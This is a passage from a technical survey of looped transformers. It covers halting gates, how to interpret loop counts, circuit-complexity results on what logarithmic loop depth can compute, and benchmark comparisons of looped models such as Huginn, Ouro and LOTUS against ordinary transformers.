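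The effect can also be too small to see in individual cases. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests a method for models that answer questions about images, which stops looping once the answer is stable or after three loops. Neither the model nor the stopping rule receives difficulty labels. The average loop count rose from easy to medium questions on all three models tested, but the largest increase was from 2.11 to 2.17. If the rule needs two loops before it can compare answers, about 11% of the easy questions and 17% of the medium ones got a third loop. A researcher could detect the difference over thousands of questions, but could infer little about a single question's difficulty from its loop count.

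### Hard to compute or hard to predict

The next token can be hard to predict because it takes a lot of computation or because the text doesn't contain the information needed. More computation could produce the right answer after "The sum of the first forty prime numbers is", but it won't help after "My neighbour's name is". If step counts were a useful guide to where a model reasons, they would be high for the first prompt and low for the second.

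Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, tested whether loop counts reflect this distinction. They trained looped language models at Apple with up to eight loops and a PonderNet-style halting gate. They then ran every token at every fixed loop count to measure how much the extra loops reduced its loss, and compared that reduction with the number of loops the gate had chosen. The results for their 370-million-parameter model are below, with tokens grouped by loss after all eight loops.

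| Group of tokens | Average loops chosen | Reduction in loss from loop 1 to loop 8 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 2.06 | 0.01 |
| Second fifth | 2.69 | 0.15 |
| Middle fifth | 3.06 | 0.28 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.11 | 0.20 |
| Highest loss | 3.21 | 0.09 |

The gate stopped early on the easiest tokens, which gained almost nothing from looping. Among the other tokens, those with the highest loss got the most loops but gained only a third as much as those with mid-range loss. Across the three model sizes, the chosen loop count had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.56 with the final loss, but only 0.21 to 0.23 with the improvement from looping. The gates also gave rare tokens more loops than common ones. In these models, then, a high loop count is a better sign of an uncertain prediction than of a large benefit from looping.

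Even so, the gate's choice of tokens helped. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the same loop counts among the tokens, the loss of their smallest model rose by 0.008 bits per byte of text, about two-fifths of its advantage over an ungated model with the same average number of loops. In Ouro, which loses far more quality when it runs fewer loops, the gate's choice of tokens lowered the loss by 0.30 bits per byte. The small model's gate also stopped at sensible points. For tokens it stopped after three loops, the third loop had lowered the loss by 0.028 nats, and the next five combined would have lowered it by only 0.011.

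A gate could follow the benefit of looping more closely if it were trained to predict that benefit. Ouro's second training stage trains its gate this way, and *RecurTrace* (2026) trains its halting unit with labels that are "continue" only when a deeper loop helps. RecurTrace combines the states from the whole prompt to make one halting decision, so its loop count may be a better guide to which prompts benefit from more computation, but it can't show which words do.

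### States that settle slowly

ACT's training loss combines prediction error with a penalty on the number of steps, and does not measure how much a position's representation changes. *LT2* (2026), a paper on faster looped models, nevertheless describes ACT as spending more loops on positions whose representations are still changing, which would make the loop count a measure of convergence. But a representation can also keep changing after the prediction has settled.

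Popescu and colleagues trained a model without a gate and measured, after each loop, the entropy of its prediction and the distance its hidden state had moved. For expressions with more operations, the prediction stayed uncertain for longer and the hidden state took longer to settle, even when the expressions were longer than any in training. In a parity task, longer strings of bits also took longer on both measures. So when a trained halting unit fails to respond to an unfamiliar problem, the hidden states may still contain some evidence of the problem's difficulty.

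Both signals rose with difficulty, so a loop count based on either could appear to track it. In the timing tests, however, the confidence rule averaged 1.26 loops and the state-movement rule averaged 5.80, at almost the same accuracy. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because the model and problems were the same. On average, the state kept moving for more than four loops after the confidence rule would have stopped. The 5.80 loops therefore mostly measure how long the state took to settle rather than the amount of reasoning.

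### The penalty and the threshold set the scale

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the training penalty by training seven ACT models of 140 million parameters on the same text, changing only the penalty, from 0.0001 to 1. At the two lowest penalties, practically every token ran for all eight loops. At the three highest, every token stopped after one loop under all but the strictest stopping threshold. Loop counts varied usefully between tokens only at penalties of 0.01 and 0.03. A map of loop counts from any of the other five models would have shown almost the same number on every word, although the text varied just as much in difficulty.

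The number of loops also depends on the stopping threshold. In the model with a penalty of 0.03, loosening the threshold reduced the average from 7.4 loops to 1.0 without retraining. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* shows a similar dependence in models that fill in masked words over a series of steps, where lowering the threshold raises the average count. The paper calls its allocation of loops interpretable because the middle steps, where looping helps most, get more loops than the early and late ones. This is a reasonable description of how loops are distributed across steps, but the number at a given step has no fixed meaning because it changes with the threshold.

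Average loop counts can reverse the order of difficulty when the runs being compared use different thresholds. Popescu and colleagues ran the smaller Ouro model on the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. With the gate, the model averaged 2.72 loops on the easy set, where its accuracy was 83%, and 2.65 on the challenge set, where its accuracy was 60%. The larger Ouro model also used fewer loops on the challenge set. The researchers had chosen a separate threshold for each set to get a good trade-off between accuracy and computation, so these averages can't be used to rank the sets by difficulty.

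Loop counts in Sapunov's Sudoku models also varied with the number of memory vectors, which the model can use as a scratchpad. With a phased-in penalty, the model averaged 11.6 loops with 8 vectors, 10.3 with 32 and 8.3 with 64. Accuracy stayed at about 57% up to 32 vectors and was 55% with 64. These were single runs, but they suggest that extra memory can replace some of the loops.

Chance in training can also affect the number of loops. Two of Sapunov's models had identical settings, with 32 memory vectors and no penalty, and differed only in their random seed. Both solved 57.4% of the puzzles, but one averaged 15.5 loops and the other 18.0. A higher count in one model than in another is therefore weak evidence that the task is harder for the first. All of these figures are averages over many puzzles, so they don't show whether a single model uses more loops on harder puzzles.

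### Using loop counts to inspect a model

A researcher who uses loop counts has to know whether the software reports the predicted number of loops or the number actually run. Wu and colleagues also trained gates with a loss that scores only a weighted blend of the states, much as ACT does. In a 370-million-parameter model, such a gate's exit probabilities predicted an average of 3.7 loops, but tokens actually ran for an average of 7.8. Tokens in this setup exit once their cumulative exit probability reaches 90%, so a token with 18% of its probability on the eighth loop runs for all eight, however low its predicted average.

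The model in the table above, whose training scored every loop separately, had a predicted average of 4.1 loops, and its tokens stopped after 2.8 on average. But when it generated 32 texts together, each step ran for an average of 4.4 loops, because the whole batch kept running until its last token stopped. Tokens that had already stopped kept their early predictions but continued to run, and later tokens attended to the keys and values from those extra loops. The exit loop therefore identifies the state that produced a token's own prediction, but not which of that token's states influenced the rest of the text.

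Within one model and at a fixed threshold, the counts are useful for deciding which tokens to examine first. The shuffling test can first check whether they carry any information about individual tokens. If shuffling the counts leaves the loss unchanged, there is no reason to trust them as a guide. If the loss rises, low counts probably mark tokens that need little further computation, at least on text similar to the training data. That caveat matters because the ACT model in the graph experiment stopped after four or five loops on problems it could not solve.

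A high loop count can have several causes, which the researcher can investigate by running the model at each fixed loop count. If the correct answer becomes more likely with each loop, the loops are probably contributing to it, and activation patching can test how. If the prediction stays uncertain at every loop count, the text may not contain the answer, or the model may be unable to find it. If the prediction settles early but the hidden state keeps changing, this suggests slow convergence. If nearly every token has the same count, the penalty or the threshold is the likely cause.

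Comparisons are safest when the weights and threshold stay the same and only the prompt changes. If adding a step to an arithmetic problem then raises the count at the answer from three loops to five, the extra step is a plausible cause. The researcher should still compare this with the effect of adding irrelevant text of the same length, a control that the bAbI comparison lacked.

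## What extra loops can compute in theory

In the graph experiment, each node could read only its neighbours, so a path of eight links needed eight loops. If every position can read every other, a model may need far fewer loops than the problem has steps. Theorists have worked out how many loops are needed for several kinds of problem.

### Following eight pointers

Suppose a prompt lists 16 numbered cells, and each cell holds the number of another cell. The task is to start at cell 3, follow eight pointers and report where they lead. The route is

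$$3 \to 7 \to 1 \to 9 \to 4 \to 6 \to 2 \to 8 \to 5$$

and it continues from there to 12, 10, 16 and 14. A model that looks up one pointer per token writes "7, 1, 9, 4, 6, 2, 8, 5", which takes eight steps. A looped model that followed one pointer per loop would also need eight.

A looped model can do better by composing the map with itself. If $f(x)$ is the cell that $x$ points to, then

$$f^2(x) = f(f(x)), \qquad f^4(x) = f^2(f^2(x)), \qquad f^8(x) = f^4(f^4(x))$$

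In each loop, every cell looks at the cell it currently points to and copies that cell's pointer. These are the four cells that matter for the answer:

| Cell | Before looping (1 hop ahead) | After loop 1 (2 hops) | After loop 2 (4 hops) | After loop 3 (8 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 | **5** |
| 7 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

Cell 3 initially points to cell 7, which holds a 1, so in loop 1 cell 3 copies the 1. In loop 2 it reads cell 1, which by then holds a 4, and copies the 4. In loop 3 it reads cell 4 and copies the 5. The number of pointers followed doubles with every loop, so following 1,024 pointers would take ten loops or 1,024 written steps.

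Doubling takes fewer steps but more lookups. The written chain makes eight lookups, while the loops make 48, because any of the 16 cells could turn out to matter. Attention makes the 16 lookups in each round at once. A written chain that used doubling would have to write out all 16 pointers in each of the three rounds, for a total of 48 tokens.

Doubling also requires cell 3 to read cell 7, which a causal mask prevents if cell 7 comes later in the prompt. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* avoids this with a task called p-hop induction, in which every pointer leads backwards. At each hop, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter that followed it. The paper proves that a single layer can make $p$ hops in $\lfloor \log_2 p \rfloor + 2$ loops, or five loops for eight hops. Three of these would be the doublings, and the model presumably needs the other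 two to find where the pointers lead.

An ordinary transformer could make the same three doublings in three of its layers, so eight pointers don't require a loop. A loop makes a difference when the number of pointers grows with the length of the prompt, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

### Why a fixed stack has a limit

Theorists describe this limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many operations must run in sequence.

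The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input length $n$ grows, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. These circuits can include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. They can therefore tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which constant-depth circuits without majority gates (the class $\mathrm{AC}^0$) cannot do.

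In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) build on their earlier proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within $\mathrm{TC}^0$. The proof assumes that the model stores each number in about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, which is close to the 16 bits common in practice. A circuit of counting gates can compute one layer in a fixed number of levels. Thirty-two layers need 32 times as many levels, and a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. A transformer with extra width or filler tokens also stays within $\mathrm{TC}^0$, as long as the added width or number of tokens grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$.

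### What a logarithmic number of loops adds

Merrill and Sabharwal then studied what the model gains when the loop count grows with the logarithm of the input length, and proved results for two problems.

The first is recognising regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading once from left to right. Tracking five different cups in a shell game is such a task, because the cups have only 120 possible arrangements, however many swaps the dealer makes. Following $n$ swaps in order takes $n$ steps, but a model can also combine swap 1 with swap 2, swap 3 with swap 4, and so on, then combine the results in pairs. Eight swaps take three rounds, like the eight pointers. Pointer doubling is the same method applied to a map that doesn't change from step to step.

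For any regular language, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that recognizes strings of length $n$ by running a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then nine closing layers. For a string of 1,024 symbols, the effective depth is $8 \times 10 + 9 = 89$. The model uses an ordinary causal mask and the same weights for every input length, whereas an earlier construction needed different weights for each length. Sharing the weights is the hard part, because each position must compute from its own index when to combine its result with another. This requires dividing small integers, which they show a transformer can do in seven layers.

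The second problem is graph connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from one vertex of a graph to another. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Each loop doubles the distance covered by trying every possible midpoint $k$:

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{some } k \text{ has both } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

Pointer following is the easy case, in which only one link leaves each vertex. In the general case, the construction must compute a result for every pair of vertices and check every midpoint for each pair, so it adds $n^3$ filler tokens to the prompt, where $n$ is now the number of vertices. It also needs some attention heads without a causal mask.

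A loop that runs a fixed number of times is an ordinary stack of layers, so these proofs also show what input sizes ordinary models could handle. Connectivity takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices, but with about 2.1 million filler tokens. With 80 layers the limit is 2.1 billion vertices, which Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded, but that would need about $10^{28}$ filler tokens. For regular languages, a stack whose layers may differ needs $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers, so 32 layers can handle 64 symbols (the paper's figure of 107 omits the rounding up).

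Zhu and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified looped transformer that stores part of the graph in its weights and reads the rest from the prompt. It can decide whether one vertex is reachable from another using a number of loops that grows as $1 + \log n$. This setup is closer to what a language model does when it combines facts it has learned with facts it has just read.

### What rests on conjecture

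All of these constructions show that a logarithmic number of loops is enough, but not that a fixed stack is too little. The second claim depends on the problems lying outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, which nobody has proved. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation between constant-depth and logarithmic-depth circuits as widely believed but still a fundamental open problem.

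| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A fixed stack stays within $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | Proved, for numbers with about $\log n$ bits |
| About $\log n$ loops recognise any regular language | Proved by construction |
| About $\log n$ loops decide graph connectivity | Proved by construction, with $n^3$ filler tokens |
| About $\log n$ written steps stay within $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | Proved |
| Some regular languages lie outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | Conjecture |
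| Graph connectivity lies outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | Conjecture |

The conjecture about regular languages covers only the harder ones, such as the language that encodes the shell game with five cups. The set of strings with an odd number of ones is also a regular language, but it lies within $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

Although each written token adds a full pass through the stack, a short chain of them does not take a transformer beyond $\mathrm{TC}^0$, because the chain has few possible texts. With a vocabulary of two tokens and an input of length 1,024, a chain of $\log_2 n = 10$ tokens has 1,024 possible texts. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. With 1,000 written tokens, there are far too many possible texts to check this way, so the argument no longer applies. The comparison with loops therefore holds for short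 chains, and a model that writes at length can still go beyond $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

Logarithmic depth does not help with every problem. Some problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit given in the prompt, seem to have no parallel shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a number of loops that grows as a power of $\log n$ cannot solve the hardest of these unless $\mathrm{NC} = \mathrm{P}$, which few theorists expect. That would mean that every problem an ordinary computer can solve efficiently also has a fast parallel solution.

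### Simulating a written chain

Doubling works only if the problem has a parallel structure and the model has found it. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* also proves more generally that loops can reproduce a written chain of thought step by step. For any transformer that writes $m$ intermediate tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, a looped transformer can produce the same result in $m$ loops if its prompt ends with $m$ dummy tokens. The looped transformer needs only a few more layers and heads than the original and a somewhat wider hidden state.

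For the eight pointers, the model uses eight dummy tokens and eight loops. A counter gives each position the number of the current loop. In the first loop, only the first dummy position keeps its new state, which holds a 7. In the second loop, the next position fetches that 7 through attention, uses it as its input and computes the 1. All other positions also compute something in every loop, but the model resets them. The feed-forward step replaces the readout and the embedding table by turning each result into a token and back into a vector.

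This construction saves no steps, because the loops work through the chain one token at a time. But it shows that no part of a deterministic chain of thought has to appear as text. The intermediate results are at separate positions in a form close to that of ordinary tokens, so a researcher who knew the construction could read them. A trained model might not store its intermediate results in such a readable form.

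The same paper also proves that one looped layer can imitate a stack of $R$ different layers if it contains the heads and feed-forward networks of all $R$ and uses a loop counter to choose between them. Sharing weights between loops therefore does not, in principle, restrict what a model can compute, but a layer that has to do many different jobs must be correspondingly larger.

### When loops need fewer steps, and when writing does better

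*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) represents a problem as a graph of small computations, each of which needs the results of some others. A written chain of thought can work through the graph one computation at a time, so its length is proportional to the size of the graph. A looped model can do all the computations at the same level of the graph at once, so the number of loops it needs is proportional to the graph's depth.

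The graph depends on the method. Following eight pointers one by one takes eight computations in a row, so the graph's size and depth are equal and loops have no advantage. Doubling takes 48 computations, but in only three levels. Loops therefore suit problems with a wide, shallow solution, such as combining swaps, evaluating a long arithmetic expression or searching a graph, while written steps suit long, narrow computations, where a loop would leave most positions with nothing useful to do.

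Xu and Sato make the comparison exact for loop counts that grow as a power of $\log n$. With $\log^k n$ loops, a looped transformer can solve exactly the problems in $\mathrm{TC}^k$, the class for circuits of depth $\log^k n$ whose gates can count. With fixed-precision numbers, it can solve exactly those in $\mathrm{AC}^k$, where the gates can't count. A transformer that uses the same number of written steps instead can solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^{k-1}$. If these classes differ, which is again a conjecture, loops are strictly more powerful than the same number of written steps.

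Their proof allows a different model for every input length, and the model's width may grow with the size of the circuit. This is standard in circuit theory, but language models aren't built this way. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows the same match between loops and circuit depth without using unrelated weights for each input length, though the model still needs filler tokens.

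Counting one loop as one written step also favours loops, since each loop in Xu and Sato's model updates the whole sequence, while a written step computes only one new token. They defend the comparison in terms of waiting time, because a processor generating one token at a time has unused computing capacity. That is reasonable for a single user, but on a busy server it would matter more that a written step needs less computation.

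Written chains do better when a problem calls for randomness. One example is estimating how many combinations of true and false values satisfy at least one of several alternative sets of conditions. A well-known method draws random combinations and gets a reliable estimate in reasonable time, but nobody knows a deterministic method with the same guarantee. A language model can use its sampled tokens as random draws, whereas a loop computes the same states every time and has no source of randomness until it emits a token. Xu and Sato prove that written chains can solve some estimation and sampling problems that loops can't, even with many more loops, provided that randomness helps with problems of this kind (another unproven assumption). This doesn't contradict the result that loops can simulate written chains, because that result covers only chains without random sampling.

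This advantage depends on the loop being deterministic. Huginn's random starting state could in principle supply randomness, although its training works against this. Looped language models also generate tokens, so they can sample between loops like any other language model.

### What "universal" means

Dehghani and colleagues called their model universal because, "given sufficient memory", it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They argue this by showing that it can act as an older network, the Neural GPU, which they take to be universal. They set the Universal Transformer's attention step to pass every state through unchanged, use a convolution as the transition, ignore the decoder and run one loop per input symbol. The result is exactly a Neural GPU, so the argument doesn't rely on attention, the main feature of a transformer.

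Simulating any Turing machine requires more memory than a real model has. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but a transformer's loops can write only to the hidden states at its positions. If each number in those states has a fixed number of bits, the only way to get more memory is to add positions. A proof can instead allow numbers with unlimited digits and store the whole tape in one of them, but no hardware can store such numbers.

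Fully simulating a Turing machine also requires a number of loops with no fixed limit, because the machine can run for far more steps than its input has symbols. One loop per input symbol is enough to match the Neural GPU. Dehghani and colleagues point out that any rule that makes the number of steps grow with the input will do, so ACT is not essential.

Trained looped language models don't meet this condition. Ouro runs at most four loops and Loopie two, whatever the length of the prompt. With a fixed maximum, a looped transformer stays within $\mathrm{TC}^0$ for each token it produces, like an ordinary transformer. The maximum can in theory be raised after training, but this brought little benefit in the language models that Prairie and colleagues tested.

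Universality doesn't distinguish looped transformers from ordinary transformers that generate tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* recounts that researchers proved in 2021 that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine by generating tokens, and that later proofs needed only fixed-precision numbers. The paper's own construction, which divides the work between loops and tokens, assumes that the right entries are already in the KV cache when generation begins and doesn't count the computation needed to put them there.

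Dehghani and colleagues also give a simpler argument for looping. If a function has to process $N$ input elements one after another, a stack with fewer than $N$ layers can't compute it. This is true, but people can easily overestimate how many functions have this requirement. The shell game seems to have it, but a logarithmic number of loops is enough to compute it.

### What training finds

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies the task of composing $k$ functions, which is much like following $k$ pointers. A transformer with on the order of $\log k$ layers can express the answer exactly, but the paper proves that a learner needs an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with $k$. The proof covers learners that rely on averages over many examples,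 which is a fair approximation of gradient descent. The paper's remedy is to train on easier compositions as well as the hard ones.

Merrill and Sabharwal got training results much closer to the theory. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track permutations of five objects and found that each doubling of the sequence length took about 4.8 more layers, compared with four in their construction.

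Looped models don't seem to learn doubling, even when they are trained to follow eight pointers. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) found that small looped models advanced about one hop per loop when they had enough loops, and several hops per loop when they didn't. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that similar models advanced mainly one hop per loop on some walks and two on others. A model that advances one hop per loop covers eight hops in eight loops, whereas doubling would cover 256.

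Ordinary stacks can also fail to learn a solution that they are able to express. Sesodia and colleagues trained a 32-layer transformer without shared weights on the same task. Although the architecture could express a solution, it failed in all five runs at one learning rate and succeeded in four of five at a lower one. Large looped models also fall short of the theoretical limits. According to *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026), Ouro-1.4B answered at most 56% of questions that required three hops between fictional facts, although it had four loops of its full stack available.

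## What extra loops add on reasoning tasks

Because its loop count is adjustable, Huginn is a convenient model for measuring what loops add. Geiping and colleagues tested it on standard multiple-choice benchmarks, and Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Depth*, ran it on two sets of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. These are the percentages of correct answers:

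| Benchmark | Guessing | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 25 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 25 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
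| HumanEval | 0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| MBPP | 0 | 1.2 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 29.8 |

After 8 loops, Huginn is within two points of its best score on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, but it is still far below its best on the programming tasks and barely above guessing on MMLU. Geiping and colleagues describe all the curves as S-shaped, with harder tasks levelling off later. But going from 16 loops to 32 nearly doubles the computation and adds less than two points on every benchmark in the table.

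A low score at few loops doesn't prove that a task needs many steps of reasoning. Geiping and colleagues also trained an unlooped model with the same number of parameters on the first 180 billion tokens of Huginn's training data. It scored 73% on SciQ. At the same stage of training, Huginn scored 81% with 32 loops but only 54% with one, which is worse than the unlooped model. Huginn's training almost never stopped after one loop, so its closing layers were rarely trained on such early states. Part of the rise in each curve therefore comes from moving past these early states.

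Compared with the unlooped model, which is the better baseline, the loops helped most with mathematics. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, Huginn solved 9–10% at this stage and the unlooped model solved about 2%, but Huginn used about 14 times as much computation per token.

Training can also change how accuracy varies with the number of loops. Takashiro and colleagues fine-tuned Huginn on 20,000 Python examples in several ways. When the training loss covered only the prediction after 32 loops, the model solved 13.4% of HumanEval with 8 loops. When the loss was averaged over several loop counts, it solved 20.1%. With 32 loops, the two versions were almost level, at 26.8% and 27.4%. Both versions were tested on the same problems, so the number of loops Huginn needs depends partly on how it was trained.

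### An ordinary model with similar compute

Geiping and colleagues leave a controlled comparison at equal compute to future work, but their comparison of Huginn with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 comes close. Both models were trained on 800 billion tokens with roughly the same compute.

| Benchmark | Huginn, 32 loops | OLMo-2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.4% | 59.5% |
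| ARC-Challenge | 38.2% | 54.7% |
| HellaSwag | 65.2% | 79.9% |
| MathQA (multiple choice) | 26.6% | 33.9% |
| GSM8K with written reasoning | 33–35% | 27–32% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| HumanEval | 23.2% | 17.7% |
| MBPP | 24.8% | 19.8% |

The ordinary model is far ahead on knowledge and everyday reasoning, while Huginn is moderately ahead on most of the mathematics and programming tasks. This fits the earlier finding that looping hurts performance more on general text than on some kinds of reasoning. However, the two models learned from different data, and Huginn's included code and scientific text, so the loops may not explain all of its lead on those tasks.

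Huginn wrote out its reasoning in the GSM8K comparison. The loops and the written steps contributed in different ways, and neither was enough alone. With one loop, the fully trained model solved none of the problems, even when it could write out its steps.

### Combining facts learned separately

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to look up who performed the song (John Lennon) and then who his spouse was (Yoko Ono). An ordinary transformer tends to do the second lookup in its later layers, so it can't use the fact about Lennon's spouse if training has stored it only in the early ones. A looped model runs the same layers again, so any fact it can use in the first lookup is also available for the second.

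In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on small models trained from scratch. They invented 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities and included every fact in the training data. The training data also had questions that combined facts, but none of these used 5% of the facts. Each test question combined two facts from that 5%.

Four-layer and eight-layer models without loops both failed completely to combine the facts, and training the eight-layer model for longer didn't help. The four-layer model with two loops, which uses the same compute as the eight-layer model, did learn to combine them. This is the clearest matched-compute result in favour of loops.

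The looped models learned very slowly, however. Accuracy on the new combinations levelled off after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops and about 2,000 with four, long after the models had memorised the training questions. A large language model is trained on most of its text only a few times, and that text words facts in many different ways, whereas each entity and relation in this experiment had its own token. These differences may help explain why the looped language model Ouro-1.4B still did poorly on questions that needed three hops between fictional facts.

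### Longer chains than in training

Kohli and colleagues tested whether extra loops let a model follow longer chains of facts. They used 200 entities and 10 relations, and started with two-hop questions. Each time a model reached 95% accuracy, they added questions with one more hop.

A model trained with six loops learned to follow chains of up to 13 hops, and up to 17 when given more loops after training. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops, and reached 24 with more loops. Part of the difference between the models arose because the eight-loop model had progressed to longer training questions. When every model trained on at most 12 hops, extra loops took the six-loop model to 14 hops and the eight-loop model to 19. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not improve with extra loops.

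Learning the rule took much more training than extending it to longer chains. One model, trained with a random loop count between two and eight, took over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops. After that, it needed about 8,000 steps or fewer for each additional hop, up to 22.

The shared block had four layers, so ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers use the same compute as looped models that run the block two, four and six times. The ordinary models learned shorter chains than the looped models they matched, and could not follow any chain longer than those in training.

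The first version of this experiment produced even better results, but they were misleading. Models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80. When Kohli and colleagues patched the hidden states on a 60-hop question, only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. In that dataset, the last few relations nearly determined the answer, and the models had learned to guess from them. In the revised dataset, no relation maps two entities to the same one, so the models can't ignore any part of the chain.

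Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found a similar effect in arithmetic. Their small looped models had to apply the rule

$$s_k = (s_{k-1}\,x_k + 1) \bmod M$$

for a series of multipliers $x_k$. If $M = 50$ and the next multiplier is 10, the result depends only on the remainder of $s_{k-1}$ after division by 5. Fifty possible histories collapse into five, and the model can forget the rest. When $M$ is prime, the steps preserve these distinctions. One type of looped model handled longer inputs than in training for all five composite values of $M$ that Liang and colleagues tried, but for only one of the three primes. A correct answer to a longer problem is therefore weak evidence that the model worked through every step.

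### When extra loops do harm

Running more loops can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. After each loop, Kohli and colleagues measured how far the correct answer's score was above that of the best-scoring wrong answer. In every model, this lead grew, peaked and then shrank, even for chains no longer than those in training. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough to make the answer wrong.

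Random loop counts in training slowed the decline. Earlier researchers had fed the input back in on every loop to prevent this problem, but doing so didn't solve it here. Kohli and colleagues had set the starting weights so that the block initially left the hidden state unchanged. When they used ordinary random weights instead, the results also depended on chance. Of five runs with identical settings, three got worse with extra loops, and only one of the other two learned to solve harder questions with them.

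A halting rule can limit the damage from extra loops by stopping the model near its peak performance. Huginn's rule, which stops the model once its prediction stops changing, often stopped these models too soon, while their confidence was still low. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring a confident prediction.

Huginn also shows signs of the same problem. It solved 29.8% of MBPP problems with 32 loops, but 39.8% if we count every problem it solved with any of the six loop counts that Takashiro and colleagues tried. So on about one problem in ten, it wrote a working program with fewer loops but failed with 32. Some of these cases are probably luck, since a small change in one prediction can lead to a completely different program.

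Liang and colleagues investigated why performance eventually collapses. They trained three-layer models on chains of at most 11 hops. The variant that received the input again on every loop and ran one loop per input token correctly answered 70.3% of 19-hop questions but only 1.6% of 29-hop questions.

Small, steady errors can't explain such a steep fall. If a model goes wrong with probability $h$ on each hop and never recovers, its accuracy after $K$ hops is

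$$(1-h)^K$$

An accuracy of 70.3% at 19 hops implies an error rate of about 1.8% per hop. At that rate, the model would answer about 58% of the 29-hop questions correctly. Its error rate per hop must be much higher on longer chains.

The model keeps the entity it has reached in the hidden state at one fixed position. In a run on a 29-hop question, Liang and colleagues replaced that state with the one from the same loop of a run on only the first 19 hops. Average next-hop accuracy over hops 12 to 19 rose from 5.5% to 83.6%. They changed nothing else in the 29-hop run, so that one state accounted for much of the lost accuracy. The signal that marks which relation comes next also faded, to about a third of its earlier strength by hop 23.

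This model has little chance of correcting an error because each new entity overwrites the last, so the correct intermediate result is gone. A model that writes out its steps can reread them. Liang and colleagues also studied a model that leaves intermediate entities at successive positions. After a few more loops, it could no longer use those entities for the next hop, even when the logit lens still identified them correctly.

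### Loops in place of written steps

Earlier attempts to replace a chain of thought with latent reasoning worked well only in small language models. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, compared several methods on GSM8K after training on similar problems:

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
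|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| Written reasoning | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| LOTUS (looped) | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |

CODI generates continuous thoughts one after another and trains one of them to match a hidden state from a model that writes out its reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a second network during training that learns to reconstruct the written steps from the thoughts. The combination matches written reasoning in GPT-2 but scores 2.3 points lower in the 1-billion-parameter model and 9.2 points lower in the largest.

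LOTUS, Fan and colleagues' method, stays within 1.5 points at every size. It inserts 150 placeholder positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and runs the whole model over them for six loops. Each block stands for one step of the solution. In training, the readout has to predict all the tokens of that step at once from the block's final hidden states. After training, the model goes from those hidden states to the answer without writing out the steps.

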